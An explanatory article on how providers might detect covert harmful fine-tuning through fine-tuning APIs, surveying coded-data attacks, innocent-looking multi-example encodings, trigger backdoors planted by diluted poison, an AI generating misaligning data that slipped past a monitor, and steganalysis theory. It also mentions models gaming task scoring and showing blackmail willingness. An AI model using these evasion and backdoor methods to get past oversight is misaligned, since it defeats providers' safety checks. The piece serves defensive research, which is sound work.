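# Detecting covert harmful fine-tuning by inspecting the resulting model

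## What is covert harmful fine-tuning, and what can a provider inspect?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a fairly small set of examples to improve its performance at a particular task or style. Several companies sell this as a service, usually called a fine-tuning API. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a version of its own model on them, and the customer can then send prompts to that version. In covert harmful fine-tuning, the customer abuses this service to teach the model harmful behaviour, such as helping with crimes, using examples disguised so that someone who inspects them finds nothing wrong. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, did this to OpenAI's GPT-4 with examples written in a private code.

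If harmful training data can pass a provider's checks, the obvious next step is to examine the fine-tuned model. Whether this helps depends largely on what the provider can inspect and what it is looking for.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning each example consists of a prompt $x$ and the response $y$ that the customer would like to see. Training adjusts the weights $\Phi$ to make the desired responses more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal like this, with $D$ for the dataset:

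$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For each position $t$ in each response, the formula takes the log probability of the desired token, given the prompt and the preceding part of the response. A desired token with probability 0.1 adds about −2.3 to the sum, and one with probability 0.9 adds about −0.1, so training pushes the probabilities of desired tokens up. The sum doesn't depend on what the text means, so a coded response with a harmful meaning is scored in the same way as a polite reply about a late parcel.

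Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, which leaves the company with a second model as large as the first for every customer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Where the original model has a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the fine-tuned model uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. A square matrix of side 12,288, the size in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. A rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. By adapting only some of the matrices in this way, Hu and colleagues cut the file that a customised GPT-3 needs from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions then take up about 354 gigabytes, original included, where full copies would take 35 terabytes.

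The saving comes with little loss of quality for typical customers. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and notes that one server can keep many adapters in memory at once. Commercial services use both methods. For example, Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says customers can choose either.

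LoRA also makes the result easier to inspect, because $A$ and $B$ contain every change that the customer's data made to the model. After full fine-tuning, the company can still subtract the old weights from the new ones, but the difference is as big as the model. Even a LoRA adapter is hard to interpret, though, because it consists of millions of unlabeled numbers.

### What the provider holds

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes the usual procedure. The customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations, starts a training job, and receives an identifier for sending prompts to the tuned model. The customer never receives the weights. Google Cloud also keeps the tuned model, and for its Gemini 2.5 models it accepts up to ten million text examples, far more than anyone could read. The provider therefore has the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model,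 and can see later traffic.

Inspection by the provider matters mainly for models whose weights the provider keeps to itself. If the weights are public, someone with harmful aims and enough hardware can download the model and train it privately. They have no provider check to get past, so they have no reason to be covert. For example, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that anyone can download the full weights of Inkling, which the company also offers for fine-tuning through its own service, Tinker.

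OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service, while Google is still expanding its own. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed fine-tuning to organisations that hadn't used it before on 7 May 2026, narrowed access again on 2 July, and will accept no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announce general availability of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026.

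### The attacker

Most research on this problem shares one threat model, a description of what the attacker can do and wants. The attacker uploads a dataset of prompts and responses, then sends the fine-tuned model any prompts they like. They may also control a few training settings. Halawi and colleagues' attack requires control of only the number of passes over the data, while *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) also lets the attacker set the learning rate. The attacker cannot see the weights or alter the provider's code. The original model has had safety training and would refuse the requests the attacker cares about. The attacker wants real answers to those requests without triggering any checks.

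Since the attacker will write the prompts, the model needs to misbehave only when prompted in a particular form, such as the code it was taught. It can refuse every harmful request in plain English. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) uses the term "attack-specific elicitation" for querying a model in the form the attacker would use. To do this, a provider must first work out the form. The training data may help, since the model learned the form from it.

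The provider must also leave benign fine-tunes alone, meaning models that customers trained with no harmful aim. A detector that examines only the model cannot directly observe that aim, and ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken some of a model's refusals. Egler and colleagues attribute some of their detector's false alarms to real weaknesses of this kind in benign models.

### Where a provider can look

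There are four points at which a provider could catch the attack, and Halawi and colleagues go through all of them.

- **The data, before training.** The provider can screen the uploaded examples and reject the job. The common tool is a pointwise filter, which judges each example separately.
- **The training itself.** The provider can mix in its own examples of refusals, so that the model's safety training survives. This changes the model and does not examine it.
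- **The finished model, before release.** The provider can question it, run safety tests on it, look at its internal computations, or compare it with the original.
- **Prompts and answers in use.** The provider can watch the traffic and block what looks harmful.

A provider can inspect a fine-tuned model before release or while the customer is using it. During use, it can monitor the model's internal activations as the model answers, as the detector proposed by Youstra and colleagues does. A filter that reads only the text of prompts and answers does not inspect the model, because it would work the same way if a person wrote the answers. The detector that Egler and colleagues built works before release. It uses a language model as an auditor, which can read the training data, query the original and fine-tuned models, and run tests before giving the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

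Before release, the provider has to guess what prompts the attacker will eventually type. Once the model is in use, the attacker supplies those prompts, coded or not, and the monitor only has to recognise them. But by then the attacker has a working harmful model, which will answer any prompt the monitor misses.

Which model does the checking also matters. Youstra and colleagues use "trusted monitoring" for an unmodified model reading the text and "untrusted monitoring" for the fine-tuned model judging its own inputs. The fine-tuned model may be the only one that can read the code, but the attacker chose its training data and could have trained it to label harmful inputs as safe.

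### Activations and probes

While a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, 12,288 of them in the case of GPT-3, and passes the list on to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier or regression that someone trains to read a particular property from them. The simplest sort, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the list $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

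$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher runs the model on many requests already labelled harmful or harmless, records the activations, and fits the probe's parameters $w$ and $b$ to the labels. Youstra and colleagues do this with the activations at the last token of the prompt. Such a probe might detect coded requests because a model may be unable to discuss bombs in code without representing bombs internally, an idea that Halawi and colleagues proposed but did not test. They had no access to GPT-4's weights, so they did not train probes on it, though OpenAI could have. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

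### Coded answers and leaked secrets

Research on hidden messages in language models covers two quite different attacks, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

In the covert harmful fine-tuning described so far, the attacker is the model's user. They send a coded request and decode a harmful answer without the provider's knowledge.

*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who fine-tunes an openly available model to steal information and publishes the result as, for example, a good document summariser. A company downloads the model and runs it on confidential material. The summaries read normally, but their wording encodes a secret from the prompt. The attacker recovers the secret from text the company sends out or publishes, without ever querying the model. In the experiments, the secret was 32 bits long, enough for four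 letters. When the secret was new to the model but the rest of the prompt came from its training data, the best model transmitted the secret without error 87% of the time, and over 97% of the time when the researchers took a majority vote over three outputs. When the rest of the prompt was also new, that model's single-output rate fell to 56%.

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, study the same kind of leak from the side of a defender who can inspect and query the model but lacks the decoding key. They trained linear probes to predict the secret from activations in the later layers, and the probes were up to 33% more accurate on the leaking models than on the originals. The comparison with the originals is necessary because the secret is in the prompt, so any model that has processed the prompt will carry some trace of it. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues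 (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, extend the work to models trained to evade such probes.

Much of the evidence from steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, concerns leaks like these and only partly applies to coded harmful answers. A leaking model need not output or represent anything harmful, so a probe for harmful topics would find nothing. A probe for a four-letter secret also has no obvious target in a model that answers coded questions about explosives. Harmful instructions run to hundreds of words, which should be much harder to hide than four letters. A company that downloads a leaking model has its weights but not its training data, whereas the provider of a fine-tuning API has both and knows which original model the attacker started from.

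### Measuring a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and the provider picks a threshold: any model that scores at or above it counts as harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign ones that it flags by mistake. Suppose a detector gives these scores to nine fine-tuned models:

| | Risk scores |
| --- | --- |
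| Harmful (4 models) | 9, 8, 6, 3 |
| Benign (5 models) | 7, 4, 2, 2, 1 |

With a threshold of 5, the detector flags three of the four harmful models and one of the five benign ones, for a detection rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%. If the provider raises the threshold to 8, the false alarm disappears, but the detection rate drops to 50%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds in a single number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The harmful model scores higher in 17 of the 20 such pairs in the table, so the AUROC is 0.85.

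A provider with mostly honest customers needs a very low false positive rate, and AUROC can be a poor guide to how many harmful cases an auditor catches at that rate. Egler and colleagues tested their auditor with different sets of tools. Two of the sets differed only in whether the auditor could run its own code, and both had an AUROC of 0.811. At a 5% false positive rate, their detection rates were also close, at 59.5% and 60.1%. At 1%, the auditor caught 4.2% of the harmful cases without code and 56.2% with it. The 1% figures rest on little data, because each set was tested in only 100 audits of benign models, 20 on each of five models, so a single false alarm makes a 1% false positive rate.

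## Why can filters on the training data miss it?

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues attacked GPT-4 in two stages. They first trained the model on harmless exercises that taught it a private code. Then they trained it on a much smaller set of harmful requests and answers, all written in the code, which made up about 2% of the text. Someone who inspects such a dataset without knowing the code sees only harmless English and a lot of gibberish.

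When the researchers submitted the harmful examples without the code, OpenAI's filter flagged 99% of them and the company rejected the job. It accepted the coded version. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned model on 520 harmful instructions from a public benchmark, and it complied with 99.4% of them in code and none in plain English. An ordinary GPT-4 that judged the coded answers without decoding them labeled only 4.2% harmful.

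OpenAI could have noticed more than that last number suggests. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) points out that the judge could also answer "unclear", and did so for 91.1% of the coded exchanges. A provider that blocked everything its judge marked "unclear" would have stopped nearly all of this traffic, but it would also have blocked honest customers whose data is hard to read.

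### Why a fixed safety test passes the model

A fixed safety test runs the model on a list of harmful requests, normally in plain language, and counts how many it refuses. The attacker needs the model to give harmful answers only to coded prompts, so adding more plain-language requests to the list doesn't help.

Training a model on coded harmful examples can also make it more harmful in plain English. When Halawi and colleagues trained on those examples alone, the model complied with 7.7% of harmful requests in plain English, which a safety test might well have caught. So they added examples of refusals, which barely changed how the model behaved in code. The finished model did slightly better on the plain-English test than the original GPT-4, which had complied with 0.6% of the requests.

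They also found that after the first stage, when the model had seen only harmless text in the code, it already complied with 25.8% of coded harmful requests. GPT-4's safety training had only partly carried over to the code. Even a filter that removed every coded harmful example would therefore have left a model that answered about a quarter of such requests.

### What newer models changed

These results describe a 2023 version of GPT-4, and one of them is out of date. The model could not decode either of the study's two codes, even when given 25 examples. One code scrambled letters and the other hid the message in lines of verse. When Davies and colleagues gave the same codes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, it decoded both and identified the harmful content. It did worse on answers than on requests and often failed to detect that an answer was coded, perhaps because many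 of the answers in that test were a single letter. Models have improved a lot since then, so a provider that uses a current model to check the data should expect to break codes this simple.

Stronger models can also learn harder codes, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not learn the scrambled-letter code and scored close to chance on general-knowledge questions written in it, while GPT-4 scored 80.5%. If the trend holds, the codes will get harder as the readers that must break them improve.

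### Innocent examples that carry a message together

Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that a better filter doesn't solve the problem if it still judges one example at a time. They describe attacks in which every example, in training and in use, follows the provider's rules and contains a response that the original model might well have given. None of the examples looks encoded, because the model conveys the message by which of several normal responses it gives.

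Suppose a model has four equally common ways of phrasing the same short reply. An attacker trains it to pick the phrasing according to the answer to some other question, one phrasing for each of the options A to D. Each reply then carries

$$\log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits},$$

enough for one multiple-choice answer. Now consider a filter whose designer has somehow learned the scheme. An honest reply will match it by luck one time in four, so a filter that flags every match will also flag a quarter of honest replies. But the chance that twenty honest replies in a row all match is $1/4^{20}$, or about one in a trillion. The evidence is there in the set of replies and nearly absent from each one. (The designer would still have to work out which feature of the wording mattered. It could be length or style instead of the choice of phrase.)

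The argument holds only if the provider allows some prompts that contain harmful text, such as requests to translate or classify it, and the model's normal responses vary in ways that recur across questions. Most commercial models meet both conditions. Content moderators, for instance, need to classify threats, and language models rarely word everything the same way.

To test it, Davies and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service to answer multiple-choice questions about home-made bombs and about stealing copyrighted material. They made two versions of the attack, and both got past OpenAI's screening. They also built two monitors from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One looked for breaches of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and the other looked for anything suspicious or very unusual. For comparison, they repeated the two attacks from 2024. The table gives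 the share of questions that each model answered correctly without a refusal or a block.

| Attack | Bombs, no monitor | Bombs, both monitors | Copyright, no monitor | Copyright, both monitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied responses, version 1 | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Varied responses, version 2 | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Scrambled-letter code (2024) | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100% | 28.2% |
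| Verse code (2024) | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |

The test sets were small, with 61 questions on bombs and 39 on copyright, so a single question changes a score by two or three points. The gap between the new attacks and the old ones is far larger. Most of the blocks on version 2 happened because the monitor flagged harmful text elsewhere in the prompt. Davies and colleagues count these as mistakes because the request itself was allowed. A provider might reasonably choose to block such prompts anyway, even though this would also block customers who handle harmful text for good reasons.

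Banning harmful text from the training data would not be enough on its own. In a further experiment, the models trained only on everyday questions and then applied what they had learned to harmful ones. Before any monitoring, they still got 96.7% and 98.4% right on questions about bombs, but 69.2% and 79.5% on copyright. A filter could notice version 1's training examples, since they now had the model calling innocent questions malicious, but version 2's examples still looked natural.

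### Where the argument stops

The second condition held only roughly in these experiments. Davies and colleagues counted how many attempts the original model needed to produce each response used in the attack. On the copyright questions, GPT-4o needed fewer than two attempts on average to produce the most common of the four phrasings in version 1, and 128 to produce the rarest. A single use of the rare phrasing proves nothing, but if it fills about a quarter of a training file, a simple count would show that it appears suspiciously often.

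An attacker who expected such a count could choose more common phrasings or use more of them for each answer. GPT-4o-mini still learned the scheme when every option had nine phrasings, and it gave only a few more invalid answers. More phrasings should make small groups of examples less informative, but Davies and colleagues didn't try checking many examples together, so they leave open how well that would work.

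They also acknowledge that the attack achieves little. The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions, and the attacker already had similar questions with known answers. They sketch a way to extract longer answers in many small steps but don't test it, and they don't consider their attack the most practical one. At two bits per reply, even a page of instructions would take thousands of prompts. Each prompt also contains the harmful question, undisguised. A provider that looked at whole accounts would find one customer repeatedly asking about bombs, which is unusual for most businesses but normal for a company that moderates content.

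The result therefore shows a limit of pointwise filters. It doesn't rule out checking whole datasets or accounts, or examining the fine-tuned model, whose weights reflect all the training examples together.

### Data with no message in it

Everything so far involves a message that someone with the key could decode. Training data can also change a model's behaviour without containing any such message.

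In subliminal learning, one model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through data that has nothing to do with the trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only outputs that were lists of integers, so there was no German for any filter to find. Under the right conditions, a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists began to answer ordinary questions in German. The experiment builds on earlier work by Cloud and colleagues, who found that the teacher and student must start from the same model, although some more recent poisoning attacks have worked across different models.

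Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Every prompt in the German teacher's data contained the name Michael. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or none. The student trained on this mix answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training wasn't the cause, because the same number of training steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German.

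Their explanation is that the student has two things to which it could attach the trait, the task (continuing lists) and the trigger (the name). In the poisoned data the two always occur together, and the task is the easier one to use. The student therefore links German to number lists, and nothing shows up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists break the link, because they contain the task without the trait, and that leaves the name. A simple regression model gives the share $L$ of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present:

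$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ measures how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and $c$, which is much larger, measures how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples added, it rises to 76%. This is close to the measured 72%, but it doesn't test the theory because they picked the constants by hand. The formula also doesn't explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

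Answering in German is a harmless trait, and the effect was weaker for a harmful one that was visible in the training examples. Those examples showed an assistant gaming the scoring of small tasks, always under the same unusual instruction, which served as the trigger. After training on these alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that instruction were misaligned, meaning that they showed harmful attitudes or aims its developers did not intend. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate was 15.7% under that instruction and 4.5% under an ordinary one. In another experiment, the model was trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher mixed with lists from the original model, and the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger peaked at 33.6%.

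This undermines a natural way to check a suspicious upload, which is to pull out the odd-looking examples and train a test model on them alone. The test model may turn out fine, but the same examples may still plant a backdoor when combined with the rest of the file. A safety test without the trigger would also miss the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and data they had built themselves, and did not attack a commercial service. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data fairly closely. In the German experiment, general instruction data had no effect when used in place of the clean lists.

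In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, an October 2026 study from Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues had Claude try to produce fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned and also get past a monitor resembling those the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by putting the misaligned behaviour into fiction and role-play. A story about a character who resents supervision is normal in a dataset, and the harm comes from what a model generalises from many such stories.

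Voss (2026) says in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, a news report on the study, that the monitor judged each example and passed a dataset if it flagged fewer than 10% of the examples, or fewer than 100 in total. Some tolerance like this is hard to avoid. The monitor that Davies and colleagues built to find suspicious training examples was right 94.3% of the time on a benchmark of prompts that models tend to refuse needlessly. At that rate, it would misjudge 285 examples in a file of 5,000. Ordinary customer data should be easier to judge than that benchmark, but a provider that rejected a file over one flag would still turn away many honest customers.

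As Balcells Obeso and colleagues acknowledge, their game was deliberately one-sided. A real customer doesn't get a copy of the provider's monitor, and one who keeps submitting new versions of a rejected dataset will attract attention. Their aim also differed from that of the attacker in the 2024 study, who wants answers to particular harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. A model that expresses resentment of supervision won't necessarily provide those answers.

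Filters can fail even when nobody is trying to evade them. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines unwanted traits that Google's Gemini picked up from supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher model write the responses removed these two traits, but dropping the prompts from the data did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples, or which features of them, make the behaviour persist after filtering.

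### What a filter can still catch

Data filters are still useful. They stop anyone who uploads harmful examples openly, and they make attacks harder for everyone else. An attacker who needs a code has to teach it to the model, which took Halawi and colleagues 20,000 examples. With a tenth as many, GPT-4's score on coded questions fell from 80.5% to 67.2%. A code can also fail to hide the harmful data. When Davies and colleagues tried to train on their bomb questions in the verse code, OpenAI's screening flagged the data, probably because bomb-related words were still visible.

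Checks for abnormal text do well against the older codes. Together, the suspicion and rule-breaking monitors blocked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the exchanges in both codes. Davies and colleagues think a better suspicion monitor would flag nearly all of them, since their prompt never defined "suspicious" and the monitor sometimes misclassified scrambled messages as legitimate exercises. But honest customers also submit files that look odd, such as machine logs or chemical formulas, and a rule strict enough to block every unknown code would probably block many of those too.

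Some attacks are easier to remove than to recognise. In *Invisible Safety Threat*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) got data past OpenAI's checks for GPT-4.1 using text that looks ordinary on screen but carries a second, hidden message. The most direct defence they propose is to filter out the characters that carry it. They call this simple and effective, but say it may delete symbols some customers need.

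Something similar might work against diluted poison. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every prompt in the German experiment, the effect vanished in all nine settings they tried, including some where the student had answered in German more than 90% of the time. They suggest that providers could standardise features that mark where data came from, such as templates and tags, but they haven't tested this as a defence. It wouldn't help if the trigger were part of the subject matter, because a provider can't remove the subject from a customer's data.

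The most promising improvement is probably to have a strong model read many examples together and let it flag a file that, as a whole, makes no sense for its stated purpose. That would address the weakness Davies and colleagues identified, and an auditor who has the whole file may even be able to learn the code from it. It would not help with number lists like those in the German experiment, because even a perfect reader would find only numbers in them.

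## What does steganalysis say about finding hidden messages?

A filter can miss a hidden message because the filter is weak or because the text contains almost no evidence of the message. A stronger filter helps only in the first case. Steganalysis has a mathematical theory of how much any detector could find, although most practical work concerns digital photographs.

The theory starts from a story the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons told in the 1980s. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, and a warden reads every letter they exchange. They need steganography, which hides a message in an innocent-looking letter for a partner who shares a secret key with the writer. Ordinary encryption would give them away, because the warden would notice a page of gibberish even without being able to decode it. Theorists usually assume the warden knows the hiding method and lacks only the key.

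### A limit on every test

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test, an idea he first presented in 1998. Innocent messages follow one probability distribution, the cover distribution $P_C$. Messages with something hidden in them follow another, the stego distribution $P_S$. The warden sees a message and has to decide which distribution produced it. The difficulty depends on the relative entropy between the two:

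$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_{c} P_C(c)\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(c)}{P_S(c)}$$

The logarithm measures how strongly a message $c$ suggests innocence, and the sum averages this over innocent messages. If the two distributions are identical, $D$ is zero and Cachin calls the system perfectly secure.

Suppose each letter contains a yes-or-no answer to some question, and the answer is "yes" in half of innocent letters but in 60% of letters with a hidden message. Then $D$ is about 0.029 bits, and the warden learns very little from one letter. Relative entropies add for independent letters, so 34 letters give about one bit.

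To get from $D$ to a limit on detection, note that any test, however clever, turns a message into one of two verdicts. Processing data never increases relative entropy, so the verdicts can differ by at most $D$. Let $\alpha$ be the false positive rate and $\beta$ the miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate. The test raises an alarm on innocent messages with probability $\alpha$ and on the others with probability $1-\beta$, which gives

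$$\alpha \log_2 \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D$$

A warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner has $\alpha = 0$. The first term vanishes and leaves $\log_2(1/\beta) \le D$, or

$$\beta \ge 2^{-D}$$

If 1,000 independent messages each have a relative entropy of 0.001 bits, together they have 1 bit. Any warden who reads all of them and tolerates no false alarms will then miss the hidden communication at least half the time, regardless of computing power.

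This limit can be reached exactly. Suppose about one hidden-message letter in 1,443 contains a word that innocent letters never contain, and the letters are otherwise alike. The difference is then 0.001 bits per letter. The warden can accuse anyone who uses the word without risk of accusing an innocent writer, but the chance that 1,000 hidden-message letters all lack it is one half.

The warden often does worse than the limit. In the yes-or-no example, innocent letters can produce any run of answers, so a warden who tolerates no false alarms can't catch anyone. Tolerating a few doesn't help much when $D$ is small. With $D$ at 1 bit and a 1% false positive rate, the inequality implies that the warden misses at least 47% of cases. But Cachin uses Stein's lemma, a standard result, to show that the best test's miss rate falls exponentially with the number of independent messages, if each has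 a relative entropy above zero.

Security depends on choosing the right cover distribution. In Cachin's example, a message encrypted with a one-time pad looks exactly like random bits. This is perfectly secure if the prisoners' innocent letters also consist of random bits, but Cachin points out that no warden would let prisoners send them.

### Knowing the method, or knowing what is normal

The best possible test compares how probable a message is under each distribution and raises an alarm when the ratio passes a threshold. The warden must know both distributions to run this test, but nobody knows both for photographs, so real detectors rely on partial knowledge.

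A targeted detector uses knowledge of the hiding method. The classic case is least significant bit embedding in greyscale images, where each pixel is a number from 0 to 255. The method replaces the last binary digit of a pixel with a digit of the message. A pixel of 100 can become 101, and 101 can become 100, but neither can become 102. Suppose a photograph has 900 pixels with the value 100 and 700 with the value 101. If every pixel carries a digit of an encrypted message, about 800 will end up at each value. The counts even out in the same way in all 128 such pairs. This is rare in real photographs, so a detector can detect the embedding by counting the pixels at each value.

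In a doctoral dissertation on hiding messages in digital images, Filler shows that this method is perfectly hidden only in images where the two values in each pair are already equally common. He also notes that targeted detectors often fail on any method but their own. The count, for instance, stops working if the sender randomly adds or subtracts one instead, because 101 can then become 102 and the pairs don't even out in the same way.

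A universal detector looks for departures from what is normal. For images, this usually means measuring many features that depend little on what the picture shows but change when someone hides a message in it. Filler describes a set of 686 features based on the differences between neighbouring pixels, which remove most of the picture and leave the noise. The features record how often each small difference follows each possible pair of small differences. In a real photograph, the noise in neighbouring pixels is related, partly because of the camera's own processing, and a hidden message disturbs that relation. In 2012, Fridrich and Kodovský went much further with rich models, which combine many separate models of image noise. They tested the approach on three hiding methods and saw it as a step towards automatic detection of many more.

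Detectors built from universal features are often still targeted at one hiding method. In Filler's experiments, a classifier is given the message size and trains on clean images and on images with random messages hidden by one particular method. *UNCOVER*, a paper on steganalysis for real investigations, uses the term "stego-source mismatch" for applying a detector trained on one hiding method to images made with another. A detector could avoid this problem by learning from clean images alone and flagging anything unusual. Rich models suit this approach badly, because without examples of hidden messages the detector can't learn which of its thousands of features matter.

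These classifiers also need a good sample of what is normal. *A mishmash of methods for mitigating the model mismatch mess* (2014) uses Flickr photographs to study detectors trained on images from one source and tested on images from another, and warns that the effect on accuracy can be devastating. Simple corrections reduced the loss considerably but did not remove it. A camera's sensor, its sensitivity setting and later editing all change the noise in a photograph, so a detector can mistake an unfamiliar camera's noise for a hidden message. Mallet and colleagues (2024) also warn that a steganalyst can hardly know where the covers came from. A company that fine-tunes models for hospitals, game studios and chemical firms has much the same problem, since each kind of customer changes the model in its own way.

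One partial remedy is calibration. The detector crops the image slightly and computes the same features again to estimate what they would be if nothing were hidden in the image. In the version Filler describes, the classifier receives both sets of features, 548 in total instead of 274, and learns how best to compare them. The provider of a fine-tuning API doesn't need such an estimate because it still has the original model.

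### Why a larger cover hides proportionally less

A sender can hide more in a longer text or a bigger image, but for most hiding methods the safe amount grows only with the square root of the size. Under this square root law, a text or image a hundred times larger can safely hold only ten times as much.

Filler's simplest derivation uses a cover of $n$ independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability $p$. The sender picks $m$ of them and replaces them with message bits, which are 1 with some other probability $q$. This shifts the probability of a 1 across the whole cover by a small amount:

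$$\delta = \frac{m}{n}(q-p)$$

Each 1 in the cover now gives the warden slightly different evidence from before, and so does each 0. When one averages over innocent covers, the parts proportional to $\delta$ cancel, and the largest remaining part is proportional to $\delta^2$. Measured in natural units (divide by $\ln 2$ for bits), the total over $n$ bits is

$$D \approx n\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)} = \frac{m^2}{n}\cdot\frac{(p-q)^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

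To keep $D$ fixed, the sender has to keep $m^2/n$ fixed, so $m$ can grow only as fast as $\sqrt{n}$.

If 60% of the cover bits are normally 1s and half of the message bits are 1s, the warden can look for a message by counting the 1s and checking whether there are too few. This count varies by chance, and the table gives its standard deviation.

| Cover bits | Replaced bits | Missing 1s, on average | Normal variation | Relative entropy |
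| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 577 (5.8%) | 58 | 49 | 1 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 5,770 (0.58%) | 577 | 490 | 1 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 57,700 (5.8%) | 5,770 | 490 | 100 bits |

In the first two rows, the shortage of 1s is only a little larger than normal variation. In the last row, the sender keeps the same share of replaced bits in the larger cover, and the shortage is nearly twelve times the normal variation, so any warden who counts the 1s would notice it.

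Real pixels are not independent, so the simple proof doesn't cover photographs. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends it to covers in which each element depends on the one before. Experiments agree fairly well with the law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) reports observing it with four detection methods. For one way of hiding messages in JPEG images, Filler found that the largest payload that keeps a detector's average error at 10% grew as $n^{0.532}$, and the largest that keeps it at 25% grew as $n^{0.535}$. An exact square root would be $n^{0.5}$.

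The 2009 proof of the law assumes that the sender changes each element independently. A sender who also encodes information in the choice of which elements to change can hide somewhat more, on the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$ bits, but this is still a shrinking fraction of the cover as the cover grows. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) explains that the secret key must also grow at least in proportion to the payload. A much shorter key leaves too few possible hiding places, so a warden can eventually detect even payloads that the law would otherwise make safe.

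The most important condition is that the hiding is imperfect, meaning it changes the distribution even slightly. In the example above, if the sender chose message bits with $q = p$, $D$ would be 0 for any payload.

### Combining weak evidence

Ker calls spreading a message over many covers "batch steganography" and combining the evidence from all of them "pooled steganalysis". Suppose a detector scores each message, and hidden content raises the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector catches 1.3% of messages with hidden content when it scores them one at a time, barely better than picking at random. Averaging the scores of 1,000 independent messages from one sender shrinks chance variation by a factor of about 32. At the same false positive rate, the detector then catches about 80% of senders whose messages carry hidden content.

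A pointwise filter judges each message separately, so it loses the advantage of pooling evidence across messages. To pool, the provider needs to know which messages belong together, and an attacker could make that harder by using several accounts.

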